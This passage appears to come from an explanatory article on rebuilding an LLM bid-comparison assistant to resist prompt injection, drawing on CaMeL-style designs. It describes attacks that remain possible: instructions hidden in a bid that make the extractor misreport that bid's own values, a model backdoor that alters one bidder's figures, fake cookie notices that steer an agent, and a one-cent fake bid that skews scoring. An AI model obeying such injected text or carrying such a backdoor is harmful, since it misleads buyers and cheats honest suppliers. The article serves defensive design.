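| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Change values and influence which branch runs | The planning model must write good programs |
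| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into, say, a database query | Shape the query | The response can't use other details from the prompt |

Map-reduce fits the manufacturer best. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply it to job applications, where a separate model reads each CV and fills in fields such as years of experience. A candidate can still hide an instruction in their CV to make themselves look better, but can't tell the model to ignore the other candidates. They recommend combining several patterns, since one alone is unlikely to be enough.

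### The bid assistant rebuilt

The manufacturer compares bids the same way every time, so its engineers can write the program themselves. They then do not need a planning model, which is an advantage behind an air gap, where the available models may write poor plans.

Bids arrive through an inward data diode or on checked media. The intake software records which supplier sent each one, so the supplier's name doesn't depend on the text of the bid.

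For each bid, the software starts a fresh copy of a small model, the extractor. It receives that bid and nothing else. It has no tools, price files or notes from earlier bids, and its only connection leads to the comparison program. It fills in a form with three values:

- the price per part, from 1 to 10,000 cents
- the delivery time, from 1 to 365 days
- the warranty, from 0 to 120 months

It also gives the page where it found each value and can mark a value as missing. The three values have about 442 million possible combinations, or just under 29 bits, which is too little to hold a readable instruction for another model.

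The comparison program is ordinary code. It rejects any form with an invalid value and scores the others by criteria that the buyer set before anyone opened the bids. The formula needs care, because one bid can affect another even if no model reads both. Suppose the program uses

score = 80 × (lowest price / price) + 20 × (warranty / longest warranty)

Supplier A bids €40 with a 12-month warranty, and supplier B bids €50 with a 24-month warranty. A wins by 90 points to 84. If a partner of B submits a fake bid of one cent with no warranty, the price part of both scores falls to almost nothing, and B beats A by 20 points to 10. If the partner then withdraws and nobody recalculates the scores, B gets the contract. The program should therefore score each bid against fixed reference values and set aside implausible prices for a person to check.

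A separate price component has access to the confidential price files. It checks the buyer's permissions, receives the validated numbers, and shows on the buyer's screen how each bid compares with past prices and the ceiling. If buyers want to ask questions in ordinary language, this component can include a model, as long as no text from a bid enters the model's prompt.

Another component drafts letters to each supplier. It receives the buyer's request and the validated values from that supplier's own bid, but cannot access the price files or other bids. The buyer reads and approves each draft before anyone takes it out of the isolated network.

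This design relaxes the old military rules at two points, which deserve the most careful review. The comparison program lets numbers from an untrusted bid influence a decision, which Biba's rules would forbid, and the buyer can release text from a network that holds secrets.

The manufacturer can also check the program before it runs. CaMeLoT, the extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, turns a program into a map of all its possible paths and searches for one that breaks a rule. They tested it on an assistant for security analysts, with seven plans that each broke one rule, for example by disconnecting a computer without human approval. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified CaMeL, which checks only individual tool calls, caught one. For the bid assistant, the rule would be that no path releases a letter before the buyer approves it.

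### Which attacks are left

The table assumes that each component has only the inputs and connections described above.

| Attack | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bid instructs the assistant to rank it first | **Impossible** | No model decides the ranking |
| A bid changes how the assistant reads a rival's bid | **Impossible** | Each extractor reads only one bid |
| A bid gets the price ceiling into a letter | **Impossible**, unless the buyer types it into the request | The letter component never receives the price files |
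| A bid makes the assistant change a supplier's bank details | **Impossible** | No model that reads bids has tools |
| A bid makes the extractor misreport that bid's own values | Persists | The false value fits the form |
| A bid contains false figures | Persists | The extractor copies them correctly |
| A bid exploits a flaw in the PDF software | Persists, but with less to gain | The attacked component holds only one bid |
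| A backdoor in the model changes a particular bidder's figures | Persists | Every extractor uses the same weights |
| A buyer misuses legitimate access to the price files | Persists | The permission check allows it |

A bidder can still hide a sentence that makes the extractor record a 60-month warranty when the visible text promises 12. The page numbers make this fairly easy to catch, because the buyer only has to compare three values with the printed pages of the winning bid. The buyer should also check a few losing bids. Otherwise, nobody would notice an error that made an honest supplier lose the contract.

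No arrangement of components can detect a lie in the bid itself. The manufacturer still has to check references and write penalties into the contract, as it would without a language model.

Fresh copies of the extractor protect bidders from one another but not from a backdoor in the model. The manufacturer could run a second extractor, based on a different developer's model, and have the program flag any disagreement. This would also catch some ordinary reading errors, but it would double the computing needed.

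Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions, so human approval is weaker than it looks. In this design a careless approval does less harm, because the draft can't contain a confidential price that the buyer didn't supply. But if the manufacturer rejects every bid above its ceiling and no others, a supplier that bids often can still estimate the ceiling from those decisions.

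### Tasks that no longer fit

The rebuilt assistant can't do everything the old one did. Suppose a bid offers delivery in 20 days at €43 or in 60 days at €39. The form has room for one price and one delivery time, so the extractor has to pick one offer or mark the values as missing. A buyer may also want to know which supplier has the most convincing plan for a steel shortage, but the form has no field for that.

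The engineers can add fields for common cases, such as a second offer. For rare ones, a person can read the bid, or an isolated model can summarise a passage for the buyer. The software would label the summary as untrusted on the screen and keep it away from every other component. The bidder could still mislead the buyer through the summary. CaMeL doesn't try to prevent this either, because its policies control actions, not what people read.

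Planning for every case in advance quickly becomes complicated. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The average program needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 tool calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection, although some smaller open-source models improved by up to 19%.

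Attackers can also exploit branches in a program. Foerster and colleagues showed that a fake cookie notice could lead an agent to a malicious website, because the program already contained a step for closing such notices. The manufacturer would create the same weakness if it let bids with a warranty of more than 24 months skip the legal review. A bidder would only need to get the number 25 into the form to avoid the review. Steps that protect the company should therefore run whatever the bid contains.

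When an action depends on a bid's text, such as following a supplier's instructions for submitting questions, the program can stop and ask the buyer. This works if it happens rarely, because frequent requests produce approval fatigue, as Narisetty and colleagues note. They regard tasks that require such actions as the deepest unsolved problem in the field. Before building the system, the manufacturer could count how often the program would have stopped during a few months of old tenders. If it would have stopped several times per tender, the form needs more fields, or buyers will soon approve requests without reading them.
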